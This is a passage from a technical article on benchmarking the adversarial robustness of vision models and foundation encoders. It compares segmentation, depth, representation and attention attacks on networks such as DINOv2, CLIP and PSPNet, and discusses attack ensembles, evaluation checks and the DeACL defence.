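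Halmosi and colleagues found this effect in adversarially trained networks, where attacks often erased small objects and left large ones recognisable. The usual way of computing mIoU, which pools the pixel counts over all images, partly hides the damage. Under attack, one network's pooled mIoU on PASCAL VOC fell from 72.1 to 32.8 per cent, while the average of its per-image mIoU fell from 74.1 to 13.2 per cent. A benchmark should report both figures.

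### Segmentation ensembles and earlier robustness claims

Croce, Naman Singh and Hein applied the idea behind AutoAttack to segmentation in their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). As Halmosi and colleagues describe it, SEA runs an improved APGD for 300 steps with each of four losses:

- Balanced cross-entropy, which uses SegPGD's weights.
- Masked cross-entropy, which leaves out every pixel that is already wrong.
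- Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, at any pixel, so a few very wrong pixels can't dominate the total.
- Masked spherical loss, which rescales each pixel's class scores to a vector of length 1 before lowering the correct class's score. A network therefore gains no protection from having very large scores.

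Halmosi and colleagues added six more attacks. Two replace PGD's sign steps with Adam, an optimiser usually used to train networks. The other four look for a small change to the image that does a given amount of damage. ALMAProx, for example, tries to find the smallest change that makes the model misclassify 99% of pixels. If the change exceeded ε, Halmosi and colleagues cut it back to that limit.

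They ran all ten attacks on networks that other researchers had presented as robust, and on versions they trained themselves. DDC-AT is an adversarial training method for segmentation that attacks half the training images and leaves the other half clean. The table gives pooled mIoU in per cent for PSPNet, a common segmentation network, using the worst of the ten results for each image.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | CityScapes, clean | CityScapes, attacked |
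|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 68.9 | 0.00 | 66.3 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | 67.5 | 0.00 | 63.9 | 0.01 |
| Half PGD images | 66.7 | 0.06 | 61.9 | 0.04 |
| Half SegPGD images | 51.6 | 0.02 | 59.7 | 0.01 |
| All PGD images | 24.3 | 5.4 | 32.7 | 16.4 |
| All SegPGD images | 23.3 | 5.9 | 31.2 | 20.3 |

Earlier evaluations had made DDC-AT look useful. In the published results collected in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, its clean mIoU is 76.0, and its mIoU under ten-step attacks is 23.0 for CosPGD, 25.4 for SegPGD and 26.9 for BIM (PGD without the random start). The clean scores differ between the two papers partly because the evaluators prepared the images differently, but that can't explain a fall from 23 or more to almost zero. The networks trained only on attacked images did keep some robustness, but they lost more than half of their clean mIoU on VOC and about half in the two CityScapes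 cases.

Stronger attacks don't always overturn an earlier result. Croce, Singh and Hein started from an encoder that was already robust, trained a network only on attacked images, and tested it with SEA, their own ensemble of attacks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* lists the network's mIoU as 75.2 on clean images and 34.6 under SEA with 100 steps. Halmosi and colleagues tested what appears to be the same network with all ten attacks and measured 32.8. The larger ensemble lowered the score by only 1.8 points because the first evaluation had already used several losses and many steps.

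No single attack was strongest everywhere. On CityScapes, the Jensen–Shannon attack did the most damage to the version of DeepLabv3, a segmentation network, trained on PGD images. It reduced the average per-image mIoU to 17.2, compared with 20.7 for the Adam attack on cross-entropy. On the version trained on SegPGD images, the Adam attack was stronger than Jensen–Shannon, reducing the average to 23.1 compared with 25.1.

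The paper's supplement puts different attack names from the main text beside nine of the ten rows of numbers. The main text's names are probably right, because the supplement's numbers follow the order in which the paper's figures list the attacks. The combined scores are the same in both places.

### Depth estimation

Kowalczuk and colleagues call their depth attack DepthPGD. It climbs a combination of two losses that also serve for training depth adaptors. For each pixel, let g be the logarithm of the predicted depth minus the logarithm of the true depth. With the apparently missing square restored, the pixel loss is

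L_pixel = √( mean(g²) − 0.85 · mean(g)² ).

The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the expression under the root is

variance(g) + 0.15 · mean(g)².

If every prediction is wrong by the same factor, the variance is zero and only the second term remains, at 15% of its full weight. This low weight is useful in training, because the overall scale of a scene is hard to judge from one photograph and errors in it could otherwise swamp the rest. The loss is less suitable for an attack, because RMSE counts errors of scale in full.

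The gradient-matching loss measures how much the error varies between neighbouring pixels:

L_grad = (1/n) · Σₖ Σᵢ ( |∇ₓRᵢᵏ| + |∇ᵧRᵢᵏ| ).

Here Rᵢᵏ is the error in log depth at pixel i with the depth map reduced to scale k, and the two gradients are the horizontal and vertical changes in that error. A uniform error has zero gradient, so it adds nothing to L_grad. DepthPGD maximizes L_pixel + ½ L_grad.

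Suppose every surface in a scene is 2 metres away and an attacker can produce any of three depth maps.

| Predicted depth | L_pixel | L_grad | RMSE in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m everywhere | 0.27 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 m on the left half, 1 m on the right | 0.69 | Above 0 | 1.58 |
| 0.2 m everywhere | 0.89 | 0 | 1.80 |

The first map has the highest RMSE but the lowest loss, so an attacker maximizing DepthPGD's loss would choose one of the others. The third map shows the effect of the logarithm. Predictions close to zero produce a large error in log depth, but their effect on RMSE is limited because a prediction can't fall short of a true depth of 2 metres by more than 2 metres. Overestimates can raise the RMSE more.

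An attacker who wants the highest RMSE can maximize the mean squared error in metres directly, because the image with the highest mean squared error also has the highest RMSE. But PGD may get stuck before it finds that image, so an evaluator should attack with both losses and keep the larger error.

The choice of loss may help explain why *Dithering Defense* reached a much higher RMSE on DINOv2 Small than DepthPGD did, despite using a smaller ε. Isolating the effect of the loss would require attacking the same adaptor twice, changing the loss but not the number of steps.

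### Detection, retrieval and captioning

For the remaining outputs, the attacker has to find a part of the system with a useful gradient. A detector's score depends on matching its boxes to the true ones and ranking them by confidence. Neither operation has a useful gradient, but the attacker can differentiate the detector's training loss, which typically combines errors in the labels and box positions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses ordinary PGD and BIM on detectors because attacks designed for one kind of detector often don't fit another, and it acknowledges that this may miss weaknesses specific to detection. In retrieval, the attacker can't differentiate the ranking but can differentiate the similarity between the query's representation and those of the pictures that should rank first. Retrieval usually has no adaptor, so a task attack on it is close to a representation attack. A captioning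 model chooses one word at a time, and CIDEr scores only the finished text. The attacker can instead lower the probability that the model gives to each word of a reference caption, given the words before it. Wang and colleagues use a loss of this form for models that answer questions about images. Even when the loss is high, the model may write a different caption that is also correct, so the evaluator has to generate the text and score it.

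### Checking that an attack is strong enough

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the search was poor. An evaluator can test for a poor search in three ways:

- Add steps and restarts. The score should stop getting worse.
- Raise ε. The score should approach the value for complete failure.
- Run an attack that uses less information about the model. It should not do more damage.

An earlier study of DDC-AT shows why an evaluator needs more than one of these checks. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) attacked PSPNet models on CityScapes with ε = 0.03. One attack used only the network's encoder, and another combined that attack with cross-entropy on the network's output. The table gives mIoU in per cent, with the number of attack steps in brackets. The last column uses the worst result for each image across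 all their attacks, including one that the table omits.

| Training | Clean | PGD (6) | PGD (120) | Encoder only (120) | Combined (120) | Worst per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 10.9 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Half PGD images | 69.0 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All PGD images | 42.5 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 35.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 |

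**Steps and restarts.** Increasing PGD from 6 to 120 steps halved DDC-AT's score, so six steps were too few. But the score after 120 steps was still more than 25 times the worst result. An evaluator who kept adding steps might have seen the score level off and concluded that the network was fairly robust, when a plateau shows only that this attack, with this loss, can't lower the score much further.

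A weak attack can also reverse a ranking. Under six steps of PGD, DDC-AT looked the most robust of the four networks, and after 120 steps it still looked better than the network trained only on PGD images. When the networks were scored by the worst result for each image, the one trained only on PGD images was about 20 times better than DDC-AT. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* used 20 steps, citing earlier studies that found this sufficient, especially for comparing models. That may hold for the undefended networks that make up most of the benchmark, but Halmosi and Jelasity's results show that it can fail when some networks have had adversarial training.

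Undefended networks can also seem more robust than they are. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, the segmentation network Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than others under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. The benchmark's developers couldn't run SegPGD or CosPGD on it because its implementation doesn't provide a loss for each pixel. They tried 40 steps of PGD with ε = 2/255 instead, and its mIoU fell to 0.35 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for SegFormer. They concluded that Mask2Former is harder to attack but not more robust.

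To check an attack with a large ε, the evaluator has to know what score each metric gives when the model fails completely. If an attacker turns every image grey, a segmentation network might label everything as background. Halmosi and colleagues found that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set, so such a network would still have a pixel accuracy of 74%. Its mIoU over the 21 classes would be only 0.74/21, or 3.5%. A pixel accuracy of 70% under attack may therefore be little evidence of robustness.

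For a depth adaptor that chooses among fixed intervals, the evaluator can compute the highest possible RMSE by giving each pixel whichever end of the range is further from its true depth. If the range is 0 to 10 metres and a surface is 2 metres away, the largest possible error for a pixel on that surface is 8 metres. An attack with a very large ε should come reasonably close to the highest possible RMSE.

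A task attacker has more information than a representation attacker, because they also know the adaptor and the correct output. They could always submit the image that a representation attack produced, so a thorough task attack does at least as much damage as a representation attack with the same ε. A task attack that does less has missed an image that is known to exist. PGD failed this check on DDC-AT, where 120 steps reduced mIoU only to 14.3 and the encoder-only attack reduced it to 10.9. The combined attack reduced it to 0.53, which confirmed that PGD had missed much more damaging images. Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesize that training on half-clean batches leaves the network with gradients that make PGD less effective.

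Pulfer and colleagues' result for DINOv2 Base has the same problem. On Imagenette, their representation attack reduced the encoder's accuracy to 0.2 per cent, while their task attack reduced it to only 4.4 per cent. The cause may be their classification loss, which they describe as the difference between the probability of the originally predicted label and the highest probability among the other labels. When the model is almost certain, this difference barely changes with small changes to the image, so its gradient can become very small. On MAE and MSN, however, their task attack did more damage than their representation attack.

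The choice of attack affects how the encoders compare. Under the task attack alone, DINOv2 and MSN look about equally robust, at 4.4 and 5.1 per cent. When each encoder faces the stronger of the two attacks, DINOv2 drops to 0.2 per cent and MSN stays at 5.1.

Three of Kowalczuk and colleagues' segmentation results also fail the check. On PASCAL VOC with both DINOv2 encoders, and on ADE20k with DINOv2 Base, the representation attack reduced the mIoU to 0.00 and SegPGD only to 0.01. Because these scores are rounded, the real differences could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.015. The encoders still fail under attack, but these results are a reason not to rank encoders by the second decimal place of a SegPGD score.

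Passing the check doesn't prove that an attack is strong. On all four encoders, DepthPGD raised the RMSE more than the representation attack did, but both attacks may be far from the worst case.

### Keeping the worst result for each image

Running several attacks on every image and keeping the most damaging result for each one solves most of these problems. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1, 2 and 3 of five, and another fools it on images 3 and 4. Accuracy is 40% under the first attack and 60% under the second. The classifier is right under both attacks only on image 5, so the accuracy to report is 20%.

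A reasonable ensemble for each task would be:

- **Classification:** AutoAttack.
- **Segmentation:** the four SEA attacks.
- **Depth estimation:** one attack on DepthPGD's loss, one on the squared error, and one that pushes every prediction towards the far end of the adaptor's range.
- **Detection, retrieval and captioning:** PGD on the losses described above, with several restarts.
- **Every task:** the representation attack, and an attack that climbs the task loss and the change in the representation together. Halmosi and Jelasity's combined attack was the only one of theirs that exposed DDC-AT.

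The number of attacks can differ between ensembles. A sensible rule is to keep adding different attacks to a task's ensemble until a new one lowers the combined score by less than its standard error. For dense tasks, every attack has to run on every image, because a later attack may still make a bad prediction worse.

How to select the worst result depends on the metric. For depth, the evaluator keeps the attack with the largest total squared error on each image. This gives the highest pooled RMSE that any combination of these attacks can produce, because the choice for one image doesn't affect what the others contribute. For mIoU averaged over images, keeping the lowest value for each image likewise gives the lowest average.

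Pooled mIoU adds up the pixel counts of all images before computing IoU, so the attack that gives the lowest mIoU on one image may not be the one that lowers the pooled figure most. Halmosi and colleagues tested ten attacks on a DeepLabv3 model for PASCAL VOC that was trained only on SegPGD images. Choosing the worst attack for each image gave a pooled mIoU of 6.20, while using one of the attacks alone on every image gave 6.15. The difference is tiny, but a benchmark that reports pooled mIoU should publish whichever of these two figures is lower.

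The candidates should also include the unattacked image, so that an attack that accidentally improves a prediction doesn't raise the average. An attacked score above the clean one also points to a mistake. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* lists an mIoU of 79.5 under one attack for a network whose clean mIoU is 75.2, but the accuracy beside it is only 48.6, so the two attacked figures were probably swapped.

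Finally, the benchmark should publish each attack's score beside the combined one. Once the ensemble includes the representation attack, that attack can't beat the combined score, so readers who see only the combined score can't tell when a task attack has failed. Separate scores also let other researchers drop attacks that never contribute and see which loss needs replacing.

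## Attacking the representation or attacking through the adaptor

Anyone who has downloaded a public encoder can run a representation attack on it without knowing the adaptor or even the task. Kowalczuk et al. and Pulfer et al. ran both kinds of attack on the same encoders. The two kinds often do similar damage, but on some tasks a benchmark that used only representation attacks would make encoders look much safer than they are.

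### Distance and angle

Kowalczuk and colleagues call their representation attack EmbedAttack. If f(x) is the encoder's output for image x, the attack uses PGD to find the change δ that gives

max ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The random start is essential here, because the gradient gives PGD no direction to follow at the original image.

Pulfer and colleagues measure the angle between the two representations instead of the distance. Their task-agnostic attack works as follows.

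1. Run the encoder on a set of training images and average the representations. Call the average μ.
2. Subtract μ from the original image's representation z and from the attacked image's representation z′.
3. Use PGD to lower the cosine similarity cos(z′ − μ, z − μ), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Subtracting the average, or centring, matters when all of an encoder's representations share a large common part. Suppose the average is (10, 0), the original image gives (10, 1) and the attacked image gives (10, −1). Without centring, the cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, which suggests almost no change. After centring, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their similarity is −1.

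Pulfer and colleagues found that the average lies far from zero in several encoders, including DINO Base, and describe centring as necessary. However, the benefit was modest in their own test on Imagenette, where centring lowered MAE's accuracy under attack from 9.2 to 6.2 per cent but changed it by at most 0.5 points for DINO, DINOv2 and MSN.

Centring may matter more for SigLIP, the encoder inside PaliGemma. *Dithering Defense* attacks SigLIP with PGD and a cosine loss without centring, at a PSNR of about 40 dB, and reduces accuracy on counting questions from 72.7 to 50.3 per cent. Pulfer and colleagues' centred attack reduces accuracy to 38.7 per cent at the same PSNR. The studies also used different values of ε, so centring may not explain the whole gap.

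The distance and angle losses can lead to different images. Suppose the average is zero, the original representation is (1, 0), and the attacker can reach either (3, 0) or (0, 1). The distances are 2 and 1.41, so EmbedAttack would produce (3, 0). The cosine similarities are 1 and 0, so Pulfer and colleagues' attack would produce (0, 1). A linear classifier without bias terms would give (3, 0) the same label as the original, because every class score triples, but a depth adaptor might still give a very different answer.

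If all representations have length 1 and their average is zero, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 · cosine similarity, and the two losses rank images identically. A benchmark should therefore specify whether it rescales or centres the representation before measuring the change.

### Which tokens to attack

EmbedAttack targets the class token for classification and the patch tokens for segmentation and depth estimation, so it is two attacks. The attacker has to know whether the task is dense, and the classifier and the segmentation adaptor receive different adversarial images. The results show that each task is vulnerable to a representation attack, but not that a single image can defeat all three.

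The depth estimation adaptor uses the class token as well as the patch tokens, but EmbedAttack's loss covers only the patch tokens. The attack will probably change the class token too, but it doesn't optimize for that change.

Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2's class token, its patch tokens, and both together. They scored each set of attacked images on both classification and segmentation, which is the right test of whether one image can cause several tasks to fail.

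Benchmark designers also have to choose which layer to attack. In DINOv2 Small, attacking the class token at the sixth of the twelve layers left classification accuracy at 91.1 per cent, while attacking it at the last layer reduced accuracy to 7.5 per cent. Attacks on the third layer did far more damage than attacks on the fifth or sixth, and Pulfer and colleagues do not establish why. Final-layer attacks are a sensible default because simple adaptors use the final layer's output.

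### Results on undefended DINO and DINOv2 encoders

The table gives Kowalczuk and colleagues' scores for the three encoders without a defence. Each cell lists the clean score, then the score under EmbedAttack, then the score under the task attack. The metric is accuracy for the first three datasets, mIoU for the next three and RMSE for NYU-Depth.

| Dataset | DINOv2 Small | DINOv2 Base | DINO Base |
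|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.94 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.01 / 0.00 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.82 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| STL10 | 0.98 / 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| ADE20k | 0.42 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.01 / 0.01 |
| CityScapes | 0.65 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.68 / 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 0.06 / 0.06 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.83 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.56 / 0.06 / 0.00 |
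| NYU-Depth | 0.49 / 1.54 / 2.60 | 0.46 / 1.29 / 2.74 | 0.61 / 1.28 / 1.79 |

EmbedAttack uses no adaptor or labels, but it did nearly as much damage as the task attacks on classification and segmentation. The paper's text gives an mIoU of 0 for every undefended encoder, but DINO's was 0.06 on two datasets. The one large exception was DINOv2 Base on the ten-class STL10 dataset, where accuracy was 0.20 under EmbedAttack, twice the chance level, and 0.00 under PGD on the classifier.

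In depth estimation, by contrast, EmbedAttack raised the error of DINOv2 Base by 0.83, whereas the task attack raised it by 2.28. The encoders also rank differently under the two attacks. Under EmbedAttack, DINO and DINOv2 Base are nearly tied (1.28 and 1.29) and DINOv2 Small is the worst. Under the task attack, DINO is clearly the best and DINOv2 Base is the worst.

A likely reason is that RMSE depends on the size of the errors, whereas all wrong labels count equally. Almost any large change to the class token will produce a wrong label, but to produce a high RMSE, the attacker has to move the predicted depths far from the true ones. A loss computed without the adaptor doesn't measure whether a change does this.

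### Attacks made for one task and scored on another

Pulfer and colleagues' results for DINOv2 on PASCAL VOC, at 40 dB, are in per cent. Classification is accuracy and segmentation is mIoU.

| What the attack targets | Small, classification | Small, segmentation | Base, classification | Base, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
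| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification adaptor | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation adaptor | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The attack through the segmentation adaptor left the Small encoder with 40.6 per cent classification accuracy. The attack on the patch tokens, which used no adaptor, reduced classification to 0.1 per cent and segmentation to 11.6. For an attacker who wants one image to defeat both tasks, the patch tokens are the best target in the table. Adding the class token to the loss made the attack slightly weaker on both tasks.

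Attacks on classification transferred to segmentation better than the reverse, possibly because Pulfer and colleagues' segmentation adaptor also uses the class token. The transfer might be weaker with Kowalczuk and colleagues' segmentation adaptor, which doesn't use that token.

In Pulfer and colleagues' example images, an attack on classification often left the outlines of the segmented objects almost the same but changed the class assigned to the whole object. An mIoU of 19.8 can therefore result from wrong outlines or wrong classes. An application that only needs an object's outline might still work under this attack, despite the low mIoU.

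Representation attacks also work on systems with no trained adaptor. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, can classify an image by comparing its representation with those of the class names. Pulfer and colleagues' attack cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, from 55.95 to 0.03 per cent.

### Relative efficiency

To compare a representation attack with a task attack, Pulfer and colleagues define its relative efficiency:

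η = 100 × (score under the representation attack − clean score) / (score under the task attack − clean score).

A value of 0 means that the representation attack did no damage, and 100 means that it did as much as the task attack. For the class-token attack on DINOv2 Small, scored on segmentation,

η = 100 × (19.2 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4) = 100 × 62.2 / 72.2 ≈ 86%.

The formula also works for RMSE, because both differences change sign. It gives 50% for DINOv2 Small, 36% for DINOv2 Base and 57% for DINO on Kowalczuk and colleagues' depth results.

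The patch-token attack on DINOv2 Base has a relative efficiency of 102% on segmentation because it reduced the mIoU to 7.5, while the task attack reduced it only to 8.9. A thorough task attack does at least as much damage as a representation attack, so a value above 100% means that the task attack in the denominator was too weak. With 7.5 as the reference, the task attack scores 98%, and the class-token attack drops from 80% to 78%.

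An efficiency below 100% doesn't prove that the task attack was strong. Pulfer and colleagues report the mIoU of DINOv2 Small under the segmentation attack as 9.2 in one table and 11.8 in another, apparently for the same set-up. The patch-token attack's efficiency is 97% with the first figure and just over 100% with the second.

Because the measure is a ratio, it can also mislead in comparisons between encoders. Pulfer and colleagues observe that representation attacks have a higher relative efficiency on smaller encoders, and suggest that this is because smaller encoders have fewer dimensions. But the ratio would also be higher if the task attack worked less well on small encoders. Benchmarks that report relative efficiency should also report the three scores used to calculate it.

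### Can one encoder score replace the task tests?

A single score for how far the representation moves would save a benchmark a great deal of work, because it needs no adaptors, labels or task losses. There is evidence that such a score works for ordinary image damage. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* introduces DivergenceRadius, which measures how widely an image's representations spread when the image is damaged to different degrees. The encoder processes several versions of one image, for example at five levels of JPEG compression, and each representation is rescaled to length 1. DivergenceRadius is the radius r of the smallest ball that contains them all:

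minimise r such that, for some centre c, ‖f(xₖ) − c‖₂ ≤ r for every version xₖ.

DivergenceRadius is 0 if all the versions have the same representation, and it can't exceed 1. Adding more versions can never lower it. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a DivergenceRadius of 1, the worst possible value. A simpler measure, the smallest cosine similarity between any two of them rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that higher is worse, would give only 0.75.

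The paper tests six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders on nine kinds of damage and finds that a larger spread goes with lower accuracy and higher depth error. Across the nine kinds, average spread and lost classification accuracy have a correlation of 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset and classifier. The simpler cosine measure does almost as well.

These correlations are high, but each is computed from only nine points for a single encoder. They show that the kinds of damage that move an encoder's representation most also reduce its accuracy most. A benchmark has to compare encoders, though, and these correlations don't show that the encoder with the smallest spread loses the least accuracy.

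Adversarial images raise a more basic problem because an attacker who knows the adaptor can change its output by moving the representation only a short way, in the few directions that affect that output. Blur and compression aren't aimed at any particular adaptor, so when they move the representation further, they usually also move it further in those directions.

Suppose the representation has two numbers. A classification adaptor predicts "car" if the first number is positive and "bus" if it is negative. A depth adaptor outputs the second number as a distance in metres, and the true distance is 2 metres.

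| Image | Representation | Distance moved | Label | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.2, 2.0) | 0 | Car | 0 m |
| Change A | (0.2, 3.0) | 1.0 | Car | 1.0 m |
| Change B | (−0.1, 2.0) | 0.3 | Bus | 0 m |

Change A moves the representation more than three times as far as change B, but the label stays correct. If an attacker can cause only change A in one encoder and only change B in another, a score based on distance ranks the second encoder as more robust. That ranking is correct for depth estimation but wrong for classification. A representation attack that could cause either change would produce A, so it would not reveal that the classifier can fail.

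Pulfer and colleagues' results for DINOv2 Small may contain a real case. They recorded classification accuracy and how far each attack turned the final class token from its original direction.

| Attack | Cosine similarity of class token | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, last layer | −0.8 | 7.5 |
| Class token, layer 11 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Patch tokens, last layer | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The attack that turned the class token the furthest also left the most images correctly classified. Pulfer and colleagues don't specify which tokens their classification adaptor uses. If it also uses patch tokens, that could explain the last row, though it would less obviously explain the small difference between the first two rows.

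A score based on distance could still guarantee that the label won't change when the representation moves little enough. In the two-number example, the label can't change if no permitted attack moves the representation by 0.2 or more. For a real linear adaptor, the safe distance depends on its norm and margin. But the evaluator would need a proven upper limit on the movement, which PGD can't provide.

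### Attacks on attention

A representation attack can also target the encoder's internal calculations. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) attacks the attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from every other token. Each token's weights are positive and add up to 1. The attack multiplies each clean weight by the corresponding attacked weight, adds up the products over the last layer's patch tokens, and lowers the total. If a token's clean weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), keeping them gives 0.66, while changing them to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) gives 0.17. The token then takes most of its information from a part of the image that previously contributed little.

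Silva and colleagues compared this attention loss with an embedding loss, the ℓ2 distance between the clean and attacked representations, and also combined the two. As printed, their combined formula minimises the distance, which would keep the attacked representation close to the clean one, so a minus sign is probably missing.

| Task and measure | ε | Embedding loss | Attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
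| Classification, images fooled (%) | 2/255 | 97.9 | 86.4 |
| Finding an image's caption on Flickr30K, failures at first rank (%) | 2/255 | 99.3 | 89.8 |
| Captioning on COCO, CIDEr (clean 129.1) | 8/255 | 19.4 | 7.9 |
| Depth on NYU-Depth, RMSE (clean 0.46) | 8/255 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Segmentation on ADE20k, mIoU (clean 0.450) | 8/255 | 0.044 | 0.010 |

The embedding loss did more damage on classification and retrieval, and the attention loss did more on captioning, depth and segmentation. Silva and colleagues say this is because the last three tasks depend more on spatial detail. The pattern is plausible, but the encoder changes along with the task. For example, the retrieval results come from CLIP, and the depth and segmentation results come from DINOv2 Base.

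The embedding loss may also have been weak on the dense tasks. With the same ε on DINOv2 Base, EmbedAttack raised the depth error to 1.29 and cut the ADE20k mIoU to 0.00 by attacking the patch tokens, close to what the attention loss achieved. Silva and colleagues used 250 iterations and EmbedAttack used 20, so the weakness is probably not due to too few steps. Which tokens an attack targets may matter more than whether it targets attention or the output.

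Silva and colleagues' comparison with task attacks also needs caution. Their clean scores and their scores under DepthPGD and SegPGD match those of Kowalczuk and colleagues almost exactly, so they were probably taken from that paper. They present their mIoU of 0.008 on DINOv2 Small as a slight improvement on SegPGD's 0.010, but SegPGD ran for 20 steps and its published score is rounded to 0.01. On DINOv2 Base, DepthPGD remained far stronger than their attack, at 2.74 compared with 1.35.

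### Transfer between CLIP and models built from it

Attacks transfer much less well between tasks when each task has its own version of the encoder. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector that uses a fine-tuned version of CLIP's encoder. They measured CLIP by how often it ranked an image's correct caption first, and DenseCLIP by its mean average precision. All attacks used ε = 8/255.

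| Attack | Correct caption first (%) | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.24 | 24.0 |
| PGD on CLIP | 0.1 | 20.3 |
| PGD on DenseCLIP | 42.08 | 0.0 |
| PGD on both losses at once | 39.1 | 0.0 |
| Two-stage attack | 0.24 | 5.1 |

The attack on CLIP lowered detection precision by about 15%, and the attack on the detector lowered CLIP's retrieval score by 9%. The attack on the detector therefore transferred worse in this comparison, although according to the paper's abstract, attacks made on detailed tasks such as detection often transfer better.

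Combining the two losses didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients often pointed in different directions and that the detector's gradient dominated. Their two-stage attack first uses a perturbation budget of 6/255 on the detector, then 2/255 on CLIP. It damaged both models badly, although the paper reports the drop in detection precision as 78.8% in one table and 89.8% in another.

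These results are consistent with the strong transfer between tasks on DINOv2. Pulfer and colleagues' adaptors shared one frozen encoder, whereas DenseCLIP's encoder has different weights from CLIP's, so the weak transfer could come from the change of weights as much as from the change of task. The DINOv2 results are more relevant to a benchmark of frozen encoders. Still, the results of the two-stage attack suggest that an evaluator who wants one image to defeat several tasks shouldn't rely on summing the task losses.

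### Separate columns for separate attackers

A benchmark can mix the two kinds of attack without making this obvious. *Dithering Defense* attacks classification, segmentation and depth estimation through the adaptor, but attacks only the representation for retrieval, captioning and question answering. Under PGD, DINOv2's classification accuracy falls from 94.9% to 0.0%, while PaliGemma's accuracy on yes/no questions falls from 95.9% to 82.4%. The smaller drop doesn't show that question answering is more robust, because the attacker had no access to the language model or the correct answer, and guessing alone can give about 50% on yes/no questions.

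The two kinds of attack represent attackers with different knowledge, and each deserves its own column:

- **Encoder only.** The attacker has the public encoder but not the adaptor. The evaluator runs a representation attack and scores the same attacked images on every task. If the benchmark uses different tokens for different tasks, as EmbedAttack does, it should list each version separately.
- **Encoder and adaptor.** The attacker has the complete model and the correct output. The evaluator uses the strongest ensemble for each task, including the representation attack.

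An average of the two columns wouldn't describe either attacker. Separate columns also matter for evaluating defences, because DeACL trains an encoder to resist representation attacks but protects it much less against task attacks.

The encoder-only column may understate the risk to a developer who keeps the adaptor secret, because an attacker who guesses the task can train a linear adaptor on public data and run a task attack through it. Pulfer and colleagues' tests on LoRA-tuned encoders suggest this could work well, since transferred task attacks did more damage than transferred representation attacks on all three. A benchmark could measure this by training a second adaptor with a different seed and different data, attacking through it, and scoring the attacked images on the original adaptor. The result belongs in a third column, because this attacker knows the task but not the adaptor's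 weights.

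## Testing encoders that carry a defence

Kowalczuk and colleagues tuned a DINO encoder with DeACL, which protected it against the representation attack but hardly at all against task attacks. The weak result against task attacks may be due to the defence itself, the way they trained the encoder, or tests that were harsher than the training. Conversely, a benchmark can overrate a defence if the attacker knows nothing about it.

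### How DeACL works

*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeACL, a method designed to train robust encoders without labels in less time. Earlier methods combined self-supervised and adversarial training in one run. If self-supervised learning needs 10 times as many passes through the data as ordinary training, and adversarial training makes each pass 7 times slower, a combined run takes 70 times as long as ordinary training. DeACL does the two in sequence, which takes about 17 times as long.

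DeACL therefore has two stages. Engineers first train an ordinary self-supervised encoder, the teacher, and freeze it. They then train a second encoder, the student, to minimise

L = d(s(x), t(x)) + 2 · d(s(x′), s(x)).

Here t(x) and s(x) are the teacher's and the student's representations of an image x, x′ is an attacked version of x, and d is a loss that decreases as two vectors become closer in direction. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on clean images. The second keeps the student's representation of an attacked image close to that of the clean one.

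Zhang and colleagues make x′ with five steps of PGD, which push the student's representation away from the teacher's. PGD computes its gradients through the student, so the attack adapts to the student's weaknesses as they change during training.

Kowalczuk and colleagues describe this step differently, saying that the attacked images come from the original pretrained encoder. A student trained that way would be trained only on images that fool the teacher, and such networks usually remain easy to attack directly. Their defended encoder did resist the representation attack, which suggests that their code followed the original method and only the description is wrong. Readers can check this in the public code.

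Zhang and colleagues tested DeACL only on classification, with a small convolutional network (ResNet-18). On CIFAR10, with a linear adaptor trained on clean images, accuracy was 80.2% on clean images, 54.0% under 20-step PGD and 45.3% under AutoAttack. They used ε = 8/255 in both training and testing.

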